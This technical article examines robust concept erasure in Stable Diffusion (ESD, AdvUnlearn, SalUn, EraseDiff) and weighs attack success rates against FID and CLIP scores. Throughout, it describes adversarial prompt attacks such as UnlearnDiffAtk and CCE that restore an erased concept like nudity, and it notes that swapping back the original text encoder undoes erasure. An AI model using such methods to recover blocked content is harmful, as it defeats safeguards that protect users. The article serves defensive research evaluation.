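# What adversarially robust concept erasure costs diffusion models in image quality and prompt fidelity

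## What robust erasure is and how its cost is measured

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image diffusion model, which turns a written prompt into a picture, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or the style of one painter. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. Open weights are a large part of why erasure exists, because a developer can attach a filter that blocks explicit pictures, but a user who has the code can delete it. Retraining on filtered images takes a lot of computation and doesn't fully remove the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images. On 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the unfiltered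 version 1.4. The paper's own method, which fine-tunes version 1.4 for 1,000 steps, reduced the count to 134.

Researchers call a model with a concept removed an erased model, and the original the base model. An erased model has to generate everything else as well as the base model does. Its utility is how well it does this, and the concepts it should still generate are the retained concepts. Robust erasure also requires the concept to stay erased even when someone searches for a prompt that brings it back. Training for this can reduce the model's utility.

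### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps. During training, a known amount of random noise is added to each image, and the network learns to predict that noise. Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder first compresses the image into a smaller array, called the latent. Noise is added to and removed from latents instead of pixels, and a decoder turns the final latent back into an image.

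Two networks matter for erasure. The text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. The U-Net takes the noisy latent and those vectors and predicts the noise. The vectors enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, where each location in the latent draws on the words most relevant to it. With $x_t$ for the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ for the prompt and $\epsilon$ for the noise that was really added, training minimises

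$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\rVert_2^2$$

over the weights $\theta$.

To generate, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats. In practice it makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

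This is called classifier-free guidance. The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt moves the prediction, and a larger $\alpha$ moves the prediction further in that direction.

### The ESD objective

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, takes the same bracket and reverses its sign. It keeps a frozen copy of the base model, with weights $\theta_0$, and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$, on the name $c_e$ of the concept to erase:

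$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_e) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_e) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2.$$

When the prompt names the concept, the copy is trained to match the base model's prediction for an empty prompt, shifted away from the concept by an amount set by $\eta$. At $\eta = 0$, the concept's name would act as an empty prompt. At $\eta = 1$, the usual setting, the target is the base model's prediction for the concept reflected through its prediction for the empty prompt. The base model supplies the target, so the procedure needs no training images.

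How much erasure affects other concepts depends on which weights are tuned. When Gandikota and colleagues tuned only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x), Van Gogh's style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles stayed mostly intact. Tuning the remaining U-Net layers (ESD-u) also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. They still prefer ESD-u for erasing nudity, because a prompt can produce a nude image without mentioning nudity.

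As *CRCE* (2025) points out, the loss has no term for any concept other than the erased one, whether related or unrelated. The effect of this omission becomes clearer as $\eta$ increases. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths, without adversarial training, and then had a classifier try to recognise ordinary objects in the models' pictures. At $\eta = 1$, erasure removed 83% of nudity cases and object accuracy fell by 7%. At $\eta = 3$, it removed 88% and accuracy fell by 14%, and at $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and accuracy fell by 34%. Raising $\eta$ from 3 to 10 therefore removed only four more percentage points of nudity cases but more than doubled the loss in object accuracy.

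ESD remains a baseline in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), and in *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), which work on newer flow-matching generators. Flow-matching models predict a velocity where older models predict noise, and the ESD loss applies to them with that substitution.

### Adversarial prompts and the two-level problem

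An adversarial prompt is a text input or embedding that someone has optimised to make an erased model produce the erased concept again. Against ordinary erased models such prompts often succeed. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts in which the concept reappears:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attempts in which the erased concept reappears}}{\text{all attempts}}.$$

*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ESD model with nudity erased produced it on 20.42% of the test prompts as written, and on 76.05% under UnlearnDiffAtk, the main attack used to measure robustness in this literature. A lower percentage under attack means a more robust model. A developer testing the model casually would see the first figure.

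An attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the model and the attack. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran four attacks on one model with nudity erased and got rates from 3.52% to 39.44%. The number of test prompts also limits the rate's resolution. For objects, they had GPT-4 write 50 test prompts per class, so one extra success raises the rate by two percentage points.

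The robust version of erasure puts the attacker inside the training loop. Zhang and colleagues, whose method is AdvUnlearn, write it as two linked problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{u}}(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{c' \in N(c_e)} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c').$$

Here $N(c_e)$ is the set of prompts within an allowed distance of the concept's name. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is small when a prompt brings the concept back, and $\ell_{\text{u}}$ is an erasure loss, such as ESD's. The lower problem is to find the worst prompt, the one with the lowest attack loss on the current model. The upper problem is to update the model to erase against that prompt instead of the word "nudity". Training alternates between the two because a different prompt may be the worst after each update.

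Robust erasure can degrade images of unrelated things, such as a toilet or a dog, because the same text encoder and U-Net serve every prompt. An update that changes the output for one prompt also changes it a little for others. Plain ESD trains against a single fixed prompt, while adversarial training keeps changing the prompt it targets. Over many rounds it targets many different prompts, some of them perhaps close to prompts that have nothing to do with the concept. The plain ESD loss does nothing to preserve the outputs for those unrelated prompts.

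Li and colleagues compared the noise a model predicts for "nudity" with the noise it predicts for related words, and found that "naked" was close while "sexual" and "erotic" were much further away. They argue that training aimed only at one word on the edge of such a cluster must move the weights a very long way to erase the whole cluster, and that a shift that large also disturbs retained concepts. They present part of this explanation as a guess, and distances between noise predictions are indirect evidence for it. The loss of image quality is much less doubtful. When Zhang and colleagues put the ESD loss straight into the two-level problem, with nothing to protect other prompts, ASR fell from 73.24% to 43.48%, while FID, a measure of image quality on which lower is better, rose from 18.18 to 26.48.

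### The precedent in image classifiers

The two-level idea comes from work on image classifiers, where an attacker makes tiny changes $\delta$ to a picture $x$ so that the classifier gets its label $y$ wrong. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst such change:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big].$$

This is a slightly stricter game than the one above because the attacker's goal is the opposite of the defender's, whereas in AdvUnlearn the two sides have separate losses.

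Classifiers hardened this way tend to lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a toy problem in which this loss is unavoidable. Each example has a label of plus or minus one, and one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features lean very slightly towards the label, under heavy noise. A classifier that averages these weak features is right more than 99% of the time, because the noise cancels. But an attacker who can shift every feature by twice that small lean can make the weak features all lean away from the label, which drops the classifier's accuracy below 1%. A classifier that relies on the one strong feature stays at 95% accuracy with or without this attack.

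Their theorem covers the cases in between. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate, has accuracy under attack of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data does not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution itself.

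*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) made the conflict tunable. It splits the error under attack into natural error, on inputs the classifier already gets wrong, and boundary error, on inputs it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The training loss has one term for accuracy and another that moves the boundary away from the data. Many robust erasure methods use a similar two-part loss, which combines an erasure term with a retention penalty for changes to retained concepts. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) restates the trade-off and attributes it to shortcut correlations, which raise accuracy on familiar data but which robust training discourages.

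It is unclear how much of this carries over to erasure. A classifier has to be accurate and robust on the same inputs, whereas in erasure, robustness concerns prompts that lead to one concept and utility concerns all other prompts. If the two groups of prompts relied on separate parts of the network, robust erasure could in principle leave utility intact. The parts obviously overlap to some extent, since a model that draws clothed people has to encode a good deal about bodies, and the amount of overlap probably varies by concept. Even in classifiers, robustness does not always reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. The theorem is therefore a reason to check whether robust erasure reduces utility, but the size of any reduction has to be measured.

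### FID

Most papers measure utility with two scores. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, who wanted a better way to judge an earlier family of generators. It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Both sets go through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and the values in its last pooling layer serve as a description of each picture. For the generated set one computes the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of these values, and for the real set $m_w$ and $C_w$. Treating both sets as Gaussian, the distance is

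$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w\rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

With only one feature, this would be $(m-m_w)^2 + (s-s_w)^2$, where $s$ and $s_w$ are the two standard deviations. The first term grows when the generated pictures have the wrong average feature value, and the second when they have the wrong spread, for instance when they all look alike.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by distorting photographs of celebrities' faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in unrelated images. FID rose steadily as each kind of disturbance increased, so it works well for detecting general visual damage and images that don't belong in the set.

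But the FID formula does not include prompts, so shuffling ten thousand generated images among their captions would leave the score unchanged. A model that swapped cats and dogs could still score well. FID also compares generated images with photographs rather than with the base model's images, so an erased model can score better than the model it was made from. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at $\eta = 1$, FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68, which they suggest may be because the test photographs contain no nudity. Erasure at the same strength had reduced object recognition by 7%.

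### CLIP score

The second score covers the prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, whose developers trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define the score of an image with vector $v$ and a caption with vector $c$ as

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c, v) = w \cdot \max\big(\cos(c, v),\, 0\big), \qquad w = 2.5,$$

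and average it over all pairs. The factor 2.5 is there because the cosines they observed ran only from about 0 to 0.4. Erasure papers seem to leave it out as a rule: Zhang and colleagues give 0.311 for the base model, which looks like a raw cosine.

Hessel and colleagues designed the score to grade captions for a given photograph, and they tested its agreement with human judgement on captions. Erasure researchers instead fix the caption and grade the picture. The most relevant test by Hessel and colleagues replaced one noun in a correct caption with a plausible wrong one, for example changing "bicycle" to "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and roughly 92% agreement among people on a similar task. An erased model that draws the wrong object should therefore usually score lower.

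The CLIP score does not measure realism, since its formula uses no real photographs for comparison. In the results of Gandikota and colleagues, real photographs scored 0.1561 against their own captions and the base model's pictures scored 0.1592, so a picture can score high without looking like a photograph. Those values are about half of what Zhang's group reports for the same base model, so comparing CLIP scores across papers can mislead. Averaging can also hide severe damage to a few prompts. If erasure lowers the score of one prompt in a hundred from 0.31 to 0.15 and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls by 0.0016, which is hard to distinguish from no change in a table with three decimals.

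### The usual test, and the Pareto front

The test prompts for utility usually come from COCO, a public set of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 captions at random, generate one image for each with the erased model, and compute FID against real photographs and CLIP score against the captions. Gandikota and colleagues use 30,000 captions. The attack runs separately, on prompts meant to bring out the erased concept, and gives the attack success rate (ASR). In the nudity test of Zhang and colleagues, ESD lowers the base model's ASR from 100% to 73.24%, raises its FID from 16.7 to 18.18 and lowers its CLIP score from 0.311 to 0.302.

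With several such models, the natural comparison is a plot of ASR against FID, where the best corner is low on both. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result beats on one measure while matching or beating them on the other. Take three invented models:

| Model | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 21 |
| B | 45% | 17 |
| C | 50% | 19 |

B has both a lower ASR and a lower FID than C, so C is off the front and there is no reason on these figures to choose it. A is more robust than B, but B produces better images, so both are on the front. The choice between them depends on how much image quality one would give up for a 25-point reduction in ASR, which cannot be determined from the plot. If CLIP score were added as a third measure and C followed its prompts better than both A and B, C would be back on the front.

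## AdvUnlearn: adversarial training with a penalty for changing retained prompts

AdvUnlearn (Zhang et al., 2024) combines adversarial erasure with a retention penalty computed on a list of harmless prompts. Much of the later debate concerns this penalty, including which prompts belong on the list and whether erasure needs a list at all. The method is now a standard baseline. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) includes it among eleven baselines, Li and colleagues compare AEGIS with it under the same attack settings, and *UnHype* (2026) reprints scores for it from another paper, which differ from the original scores.

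In the nudity test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding plain adversarial training to ESD lowered ASR by about 30 points but raised FID by 8.3, and the sample images for ordinary prompts look much less realistic. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the ESD loss, which has no term to preserve the model's behavior on retained prompts. They adapted a remedy from work on image classifiers, where extra unlabelled images can improve both accuracy and robustness, but used extra prompts instead of images.

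### The retention penalty

The full loss is

$$\ell_{\text{u}}(\theta, c^*) = \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c \in C_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\tilde c)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The first term is the ESD loss on the current adversarial prompt $c^*$. In the second, $\tilde c$ is a prompt from the retain set $C_{\text{retain}}$, and the bracket contains the squared difference between the noise predictions of the model being trained and the frozen base model for that prompt. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much this difference counts relative to the erasure loss.

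At the start of training the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero, and the penalty has an effect only after erasure has changed the weights. Because the change is squared, doubling it on a prompt quadruples the penalty, so a small drift across many prompts adds little and a large change on one listed prompt adds a lot. Changes on unlisted prompts are not penalized directly, so the method relies on the listed prompts using enough of the same weights as other prompts that keeping the listed ones stable also keeps the rest roughly stable.

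The retain set has 243 prompts, all of the form "a photo of" followed by an object name from a public image dataset. A language model first removes any prompt likely to bring out the erased concept. For nudity, this includes prompts about revealing clothes, which a keyword search could miss. ASR for nudity depended heavily on the choice of list, ranging from 21.13% to 51.41% across four lists. Zhang and colleagues also show reasonable pictures of objects not on the list, such as a toilet and a cassette player, as evidence that the protection extends beyond it.

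### One training iteration

In the nudity setting, training repeats these steps 1,000 times:

1. Put a random vector, in the space where the text encoder represents words, in front of the concept's name.
2. Adjust that vector over 30 gradient steps, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise the attack loss $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c_e)\rVert_2^2$. The loss is low when the model in training, given the altered prompt $c'$, predicts what the base model predicts for the plain concept $c_e$.
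3. Compute the ESD loss on the prompt that comes out.
4. Draw five prompts at random from the retain set, run both models on them and compute the penalty.
5. Add the penalty, multiplied by $\gamma = 0.3$, to the ESD loss and update the weights once, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

Each retained prompt comes up about 20 times during training. The attack starts from a new random vector in every iteration, so each update trains the model against a new attack on its latest version. This is slow, taking 78.57 seconds per iteration on one RTX A6000 workstation GPU, or nearly 22 hours for a single concept.

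### From the U-Net to the text encoder

The first version of AdvUnlearn tuned the U-Net, as ESD originally did. In that version, the penalty lowered FID from 26.48 to 19.88 but raised ASR from 43.48% to 64.79%. Relative to plain ESD, the penalty recovered about four fifths of the image quality lost to adversarial training but removed about seven tenths of the robustness that training had added.

On the U-Net, adding the penalty is only slightly better than doing less adversarial training. On a plot of ASR against FID, a straight line from plain ESD to ESD with adversarial training passes through an ASR of about 67% at an FID of 19.88, and AdvUnlearn is only 2.4 points below it. Nearly all the nudity rates in the paper are whole multiples of 1/142, which suggests a test set of 142 prompts, so the gap amounts to three or four prompts. The line is a fair baseline, although a real model may not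 exist at every point on it.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the same training to the text encoder instead of the U-Net. The encoder has fewer weights, so it trains faster, and a robust encoder might work in other diffusion models without further training. They also cite earlier research that found the text encoder has much of the control over generated images.

| Weights trained | Method | ASR | FID |
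|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 100% | 16.70 |
| U-Net | ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| U-Net | ESD with adversarial training | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| U-Net | AdvUnlearn | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder | ESD | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Text encoder | AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Surprisingly, plain ESD on the text encoder has the lowest ASR in the table, 3.52%, without any adversarial training. This is likely because the attack searches over prompts, and every prompt passes through the encoder. If the encoder no longer turns any nearby wording into vectors that lead to nudity, the search finds little. Harmless prompts pass through the same encoder, which would explain the FID of 59.10.

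Applying AdvUnlearn to the text encoder gives up some of that robustness but recovers nearly all of the loss in FID. It does better on both ASR and FID than applying AdvUnlearn to the U-Net, but the comparison covers only those two measures. A damaged text encoder might well produce clean pictures of the wrong thing, which FID is poor at detecting.

Since training changes only the encoder, the U-Net can still draw nude bodies. With open weights, a user can restore the base model by putting the original encoder back, much as they could delete a safety filter. ASR doesn't measure this, because the attacker in the test may change only the prompt.

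The same modularity also helps developers, who can plug a hardened encoder into related models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder trained on version 1.4 lowered ASR from 95.74% to 16.20%, while FID rose from 16.86 to 19.27. In two customised models, robustness improved much less and image quality fell somewhat more. ASR fell from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper and from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen, while FID rose from 23.01 to 27.40 and from 20.63 to 24.47, respectively.

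### How much the attacker contributes

Plain ESD did well on the encoder, which raises the question of what adversarial training adds there. A direct test would be a run with the retention penalty and no attacker, but the comparison doesn't include one, so the evidence comes from runs that weaken or alter the attacker.

One of these is a faster variant, which replaces the 30 attack steps with a single step:

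$$\delta = \delta_0 - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c_e+\delta_0)\big).$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the random starting vector, the plus sign means placing it in front of the concept's name, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every component moves by the same amount. An iteration then takes 12.13 seconds, and the whole run takes a little over three hours. ASR rises from 21.13% to 28.87% and FID from 19.34 to 19.92.

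Training against the weaker attacker produced a less robust model without improving FID. This counts against the idea that every gain in robustness worsens FID. If attack strength were what damaged the images, we would expect a weaker attack to restore some quality.

A difference of 0.6 is small, and the tables give no error bars, so it is not enough evidence that a strong attack is harmless to image quality. The form of the attack affected ASR more than the number of steps did. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of building the training prompt. Replacing the concept's name with the optimised vector gave an ASR of 36.63%, adding the vector to the name's own embedding gave 45.07%, and placing it in front of the name gave 21.13%. FID stayed between 19.34 and 19.60 with all three.

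The third way worked best by a wide margin, but it also resembles the attack used in the test, UnlearnDiffAtk, which puts five optimised tokens in front of each nudity prompt. Zhang and colleagues treat UnlearnDiffAtk as an unseen attack because it minimises a different loss from the one in training, but the two attacks differ less in form. Another attack, CCE, learns a new word embedding from pictures of the erased concept and inserts it into the prompt. The same model's ASR against CCE is 39.44%. Some of the gap between the ASRs for UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE probably comes from CCE's larger search space, since it isn't limited to real words, and some may come from the similarity between the training attack and UnlearnDiffAtk.

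### The weight on the penalty

The value of $\gamma$ sets AdvUnlearn's trade-off between robustness and utility. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7 for nudity, the CLIP score rose from 0.282 to 0.300 and ASR rose from 13.18% to 36.63%. Both increased steadily, so no change within that range improves robustness or utility without hurting the other. They chose 0.3 as a compromise, which gives the CLIP score of 0.290 and the ASR of 21.13%.

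Even at 0.7, the CLIP score is 0.300, below the base model's 0.311 but close to plain ESD's 0.302. ESD's ASR is twice as high, so AdvUnlearn is an improvement for a developer willing to accept ESD's loss of prompt fidelity.

The sweep covers CLIP score and ASR but not FID. FID hardly changed in the other nudity experiments on the text encoder. Across the three ways of building the training prompt, for example, the CLIP score was 0.298, 0.299 and 0.290, and the most robust model had the lowest score. The comparison of retain sets shows the same pattern. Within AdvUnlearn, robustness on nudity therefore appears to mainly lower the CLIP score.

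### Painters and objects

Erasing Van Gogh's style or a class of objects reduces image quality and prompt fidelity much less. The FID and CLIP columns below show AdvUnlearn's scores, and the base model's are again 16.70 and 0.311.

| Erased concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, AdvUnlearn | FID | CLIP score | AdvUnlearn's ASR under CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 | 39.44% |
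| Van Gogh | 36% | 2% | 16.96 | 0.308 | 28% |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 18.06 | 0.305 | 36% |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 17.78 | 0.306 | 48% |
| Tench (a fish) | 48% | 4% | 17.26 | 0.307 | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 17.92 | 0.305 | 44% |

For Van Gogh, FID rises by 0.26 and the CLIP score falls by 0.003, compared with 1.36 and 0.006 for churches and 2.64 and 0.021 for nudity. In all five of the easier cases, AdvUnlearn also has a better FID and CLIP score than plain ESD on the U-Net. So the robust method can do less damage, at least when it includes a penalty for changing retained prompts and ESD does not.

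Part of the contrast comes from $\gamma$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.5 for styles and objects and 0.3 for nudity. But $\gamma$ can't explain all of it, because even at $\gamma = 0.7$ nudity erasure had a CLIP score of 0.300, lower than the score for any of the other five concepts at $\gamma = 0.5$.

A better explanation is that nudity is spread more widely through the model. Churches mostly appear when a prompt mentions a church or a synonym, but nudity can appear without being mentioned. An experiment on the encoder's layers fits this explanation. Training only the first layer was enough for styles and objects, but for nudity, robustness kept improving as more layers were trained, while utility fell slightly.

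Under CCE, shown in the last column of the table, the ASR rises from 8% to 44% for garbage trucks and from 14% to 48% for parachutes, both higher than the rate for nudity. A small change to the encoder seems to block most rewordings of "parachute" but to be much less effective against an attacker who can invent a new word. Erasing these objects did little damage to image quality and prompt fidelity, but the damage might be greater if robustness against CCE were the target.

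The sample images suggest how erasure affects the rest of a prompt. For a garbage truck in a parking lot, the erased model draws the parking lot without the truck. For a "baby tench in a pond", it draws a human baby in a pond, apparently because it no longer associates "tench" with the fish but still follows the other words.

### SalUn, ScissorHands and EraseDiff

Three other methods reached a lower ASR than AdvUnlearn in the nudity test. None of them trains against adversarial prompts.

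| Method | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| SalUn | 11.27% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| ScissorHands | 7.04% | 128.53 | 0.235 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11% | 233.31 | 0.180 |

*SalUn* (2023) introduced weight saliency to erasure. It finds the weights that matter most for the unwanted data and fine-tunes only those, pairing the unwanted data with wrong labels.

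*Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) describes a more drastic method. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss on the unwanted data, then resets the highest-scoring weights to random values. It then repairs the model by training it on the remaining data, removing any part of an update that would lower the loss on the unwanted data so that the model doesn't relearn it. Wu and Harandi concede that balancing erasure against image quality in Stable Diffusion "remains challenging".

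An FID of 128.53 indicates far more than an ordinary loss of quality. Zhang and colleagues found that the nudity-erased models from ScissorHands and EraseDiff produced similar pictures whatever the prompt, and left both out of their main comparison. Such models get a low ASR almost automatically, because a nudity detector finds little in pictures that contain nothing recognisable. EraseDiff is still on the Pareto front for ASR and FID, because no other model has a lower ASR. Plain ESD on the text encoder keeps ScissorHands off the front, with both a lower ASR (3.52%) and a lower FID (59.10).

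EraseDiff's figures are also in dispute. Wu, Le and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* specifically to avoid this kind of damage. Each update follows the gradient that preserves the remaining data, adjusted just enough to also make progress on erasure, and they prove that the points where training settles are Pareto optimal for the erasure and preservation losses. In their own nudity test, EraseDiff kept good image quality and prompt fidelity, with an FID of 17.01 and a CLIP score of about 0.306 (reported as 30.58 on a scale a hundred times larger).

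The two tests used 30,000 and 10,000 COCO prompts, but that difference can't explain FIDs of 17 and 233. The groups must have tested different models, perhaps because they used different training settings. Wu and colleagues found, in a smaller model, that a larger step size and more erasure steps both raised FID. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) supports the bad result in a third test, reporting an FID of 307.70 for EraseDiff, against 37.35 for the base model on the same 3,000 prompts, and a CLIP score of 0.179. That score is so close to 0.180 that the two groups may have used the same weights. If they did, the third test is hardly independent confirmation. When Zhang and colleagues used EraseDiff to erase churches, the FID was 17.46 and the ASR 52%, so image quality did not collapse. The collapse seems to come from one way of using EraseDiff to erase nudity, and probably not from the method itself.

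### Is the trade-off balanced?

Zhang and colleagues describe AdvUnlearn as a balanced trade-off between robustness and utility, and as an "optimal balance" in the model card for the released weights. The FID results for nudity support this well. Moving from ESD to AdvUnlearn lowers ASR by 52 points and raises FID by 1.16. Moving from AdvUnlearn to SalUn lowers ASR by another 10 points but raises FID by 14.28. Given these trade-offs, most developers would choose AdvUnlearn.

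The trade-off has no such bend when measured by CLIP score. The first move lowers the score by 0.012 and the second by 0.003, which is about the same drop per point of ASR reduction. AdvUnlearn's CLIP score of 0.290 is barely above SalUn's 0.287, and SalUn has about half the ASR. At $\gamma = 0.1$, AdvUnlearn has a CLIP score of 0.282 and an ASR of 13.18%, both worse than SalUn's. Judged by CLIP score and ASR alone, SalUn would probably seem the better method.

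Wu and colleagues measured CLIP scores of about 0.289 for SalUn and 0.303 for ESD, within 0.002 of the values above, so those values are unlikely to be specific to one laboratory. Their FID for SalUn was 25.06, well below the 33.62 above but still far worse than ESD's.

The disagreement may arise because the two methods damage different parts of the model. AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged, so it should still produce sharp, plausible images, but it works from altered vectors, and the images may omit or misrepresent part of the prompt. FID is largely insensitive to that kind of error. The plug-in results give this explanation some support, since the CLIP score fell by between 0.016 and 0.022 in every model that received the hardened encoder, including those whose U-Nets were not involved in the training. SalUn changes the U-Net, where damage is more likely to affect how images look, and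 its sample images are visibly worse than AdvUnlearn's.

FID may also exaggerate how bad SalUn is, because a model's pictures can move away from the COCO photographs without getting worse. *SafeDiffusion-R1* makes this argument about its own models, whose FID rose while their CLIP scores stayed close to the base model's, and attributes the rise to training on generated images. A similar effect could account for part of SalUn's FID of 33.62. I know of no figure in these comparisons that distinguishes a real loss of quality from this effect, but human ratings of both models' pictures would.

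AdvUnlearn lowers the CLIP score by 0.021, which is about 16% of the useful range on this test. That range runs from about 0.180, the score of the collapsed EraseDiff model, to the base model's 0.311. EraseDiff's score is a rough floor because its pictures have almost nothing to do with their prompts. SalUn loses 18% of the range, ESD 7% and ScissorHands 58%.

An average loss of 16% could mean that AdvUnlearn follows nearly every prompt slightly less closely, which few users would notice, or that about one prompt in six produces a picture unrelated to its caption while the rest are unaffected. Captions about people are an obvious place to look for such failures.

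## Choosing which prompts to protect

How well an AdvUnlearn model still draws people, or anything else related to the erased concept, depends partly on the prompts in its retain set. A prompt too close to the erased concept can make the model relearn it, because the retention penalty pulls the model's noise prediction for each listed prompt back towards the base model's. If the base model often draws a nude figure for "a photo of a bikini", including that prompt trains the model to draw nudity again. Li and colleagues give this relearning as one reason AEGIS uses no retain set.

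A prompt can also be too distant to help. For a single listed prompt $\tilde c$, the gradient of the penalty is

$$2\,J^\top\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\tilde c)\big],$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the model's prediction with respect to its weights. The bracket is the change that erasure has caused for that prompt. If erasing nudity leaves the model's toasters as they were, the bracket is zero and the toaster prompt adds nothing to the update. The prompts that do most to hold the model in place are the ones that erasure disturbs, and many of those are close to the erased concept.

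### Four retain sets for nudity

Zhang and colleagues compared four equal-sized retain sets for erasing nudity. Two take their object names from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs sorted into classes, and two from COCO. They passed one list from each dataset through the language-model filter and adopted the filtered COCO list, which has 243 prompts.

The filter's instructions depend on the concept. For an object, the language model checks only for prompts likely to produce that object or a synonym, but for nudity it also checks for indirect cues, such as the name of a body part.

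| Source of object names | Filtered | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | No | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The attack success rate (ASR) varies by 30 percentage points across the lists, while FID varies by no more than half a point. If the test set has 142 prompts, 73 attacks succeed with the worst list and 30 with the best. A developer who chose a list by FID would pick unfiltered COCO, which has nearly twice the ASR of the filtered version.

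Filtering lowers ASR by 6 points for ImageNet and 17 for COCO, which fits the relearning explanation. The choice of dataset matters even more among the filtered lists, where COCO's ASR is 24 points lower than ImageNet's. It's unclear why. ImageNet's classes for bikinis, brassieres and swimming trunks could explain some of the gap between the unfiltered lists, but a good filter should remove those, and the gap is wider after filtering.

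Changing the list does not seem to be just another way of changing $\gamma$, the weight on the penalty, even though the CLIP score and ASR fall together from each row to the next. In the earlier sweep of $\gamma$, AdvUnlearn had an ASR of 36.63% and a CLIP score of 0.300 at $\gamma = 0.7$. The filtered ImageNet list, at the usual $\gamma = 0.3$, has a higher ASR and a lower CLIP score. A developer who wants a CLIP score of about 0.300 therefore seems better off raising $\gamma$ with the COCO list than switching to ImageNet.

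### Training and testing on COCO

The CLIP score may favor the adopted retain set in that comparison, because the set names COCO's object classes and the utility test uses COCO captions. A caption about a bus beside a bench, for example, tests two objects that the penalty may have protected by name. The FID and CLIP score could therefore overstate how well the model draws things that appear in neither the retain set nor the test captions.

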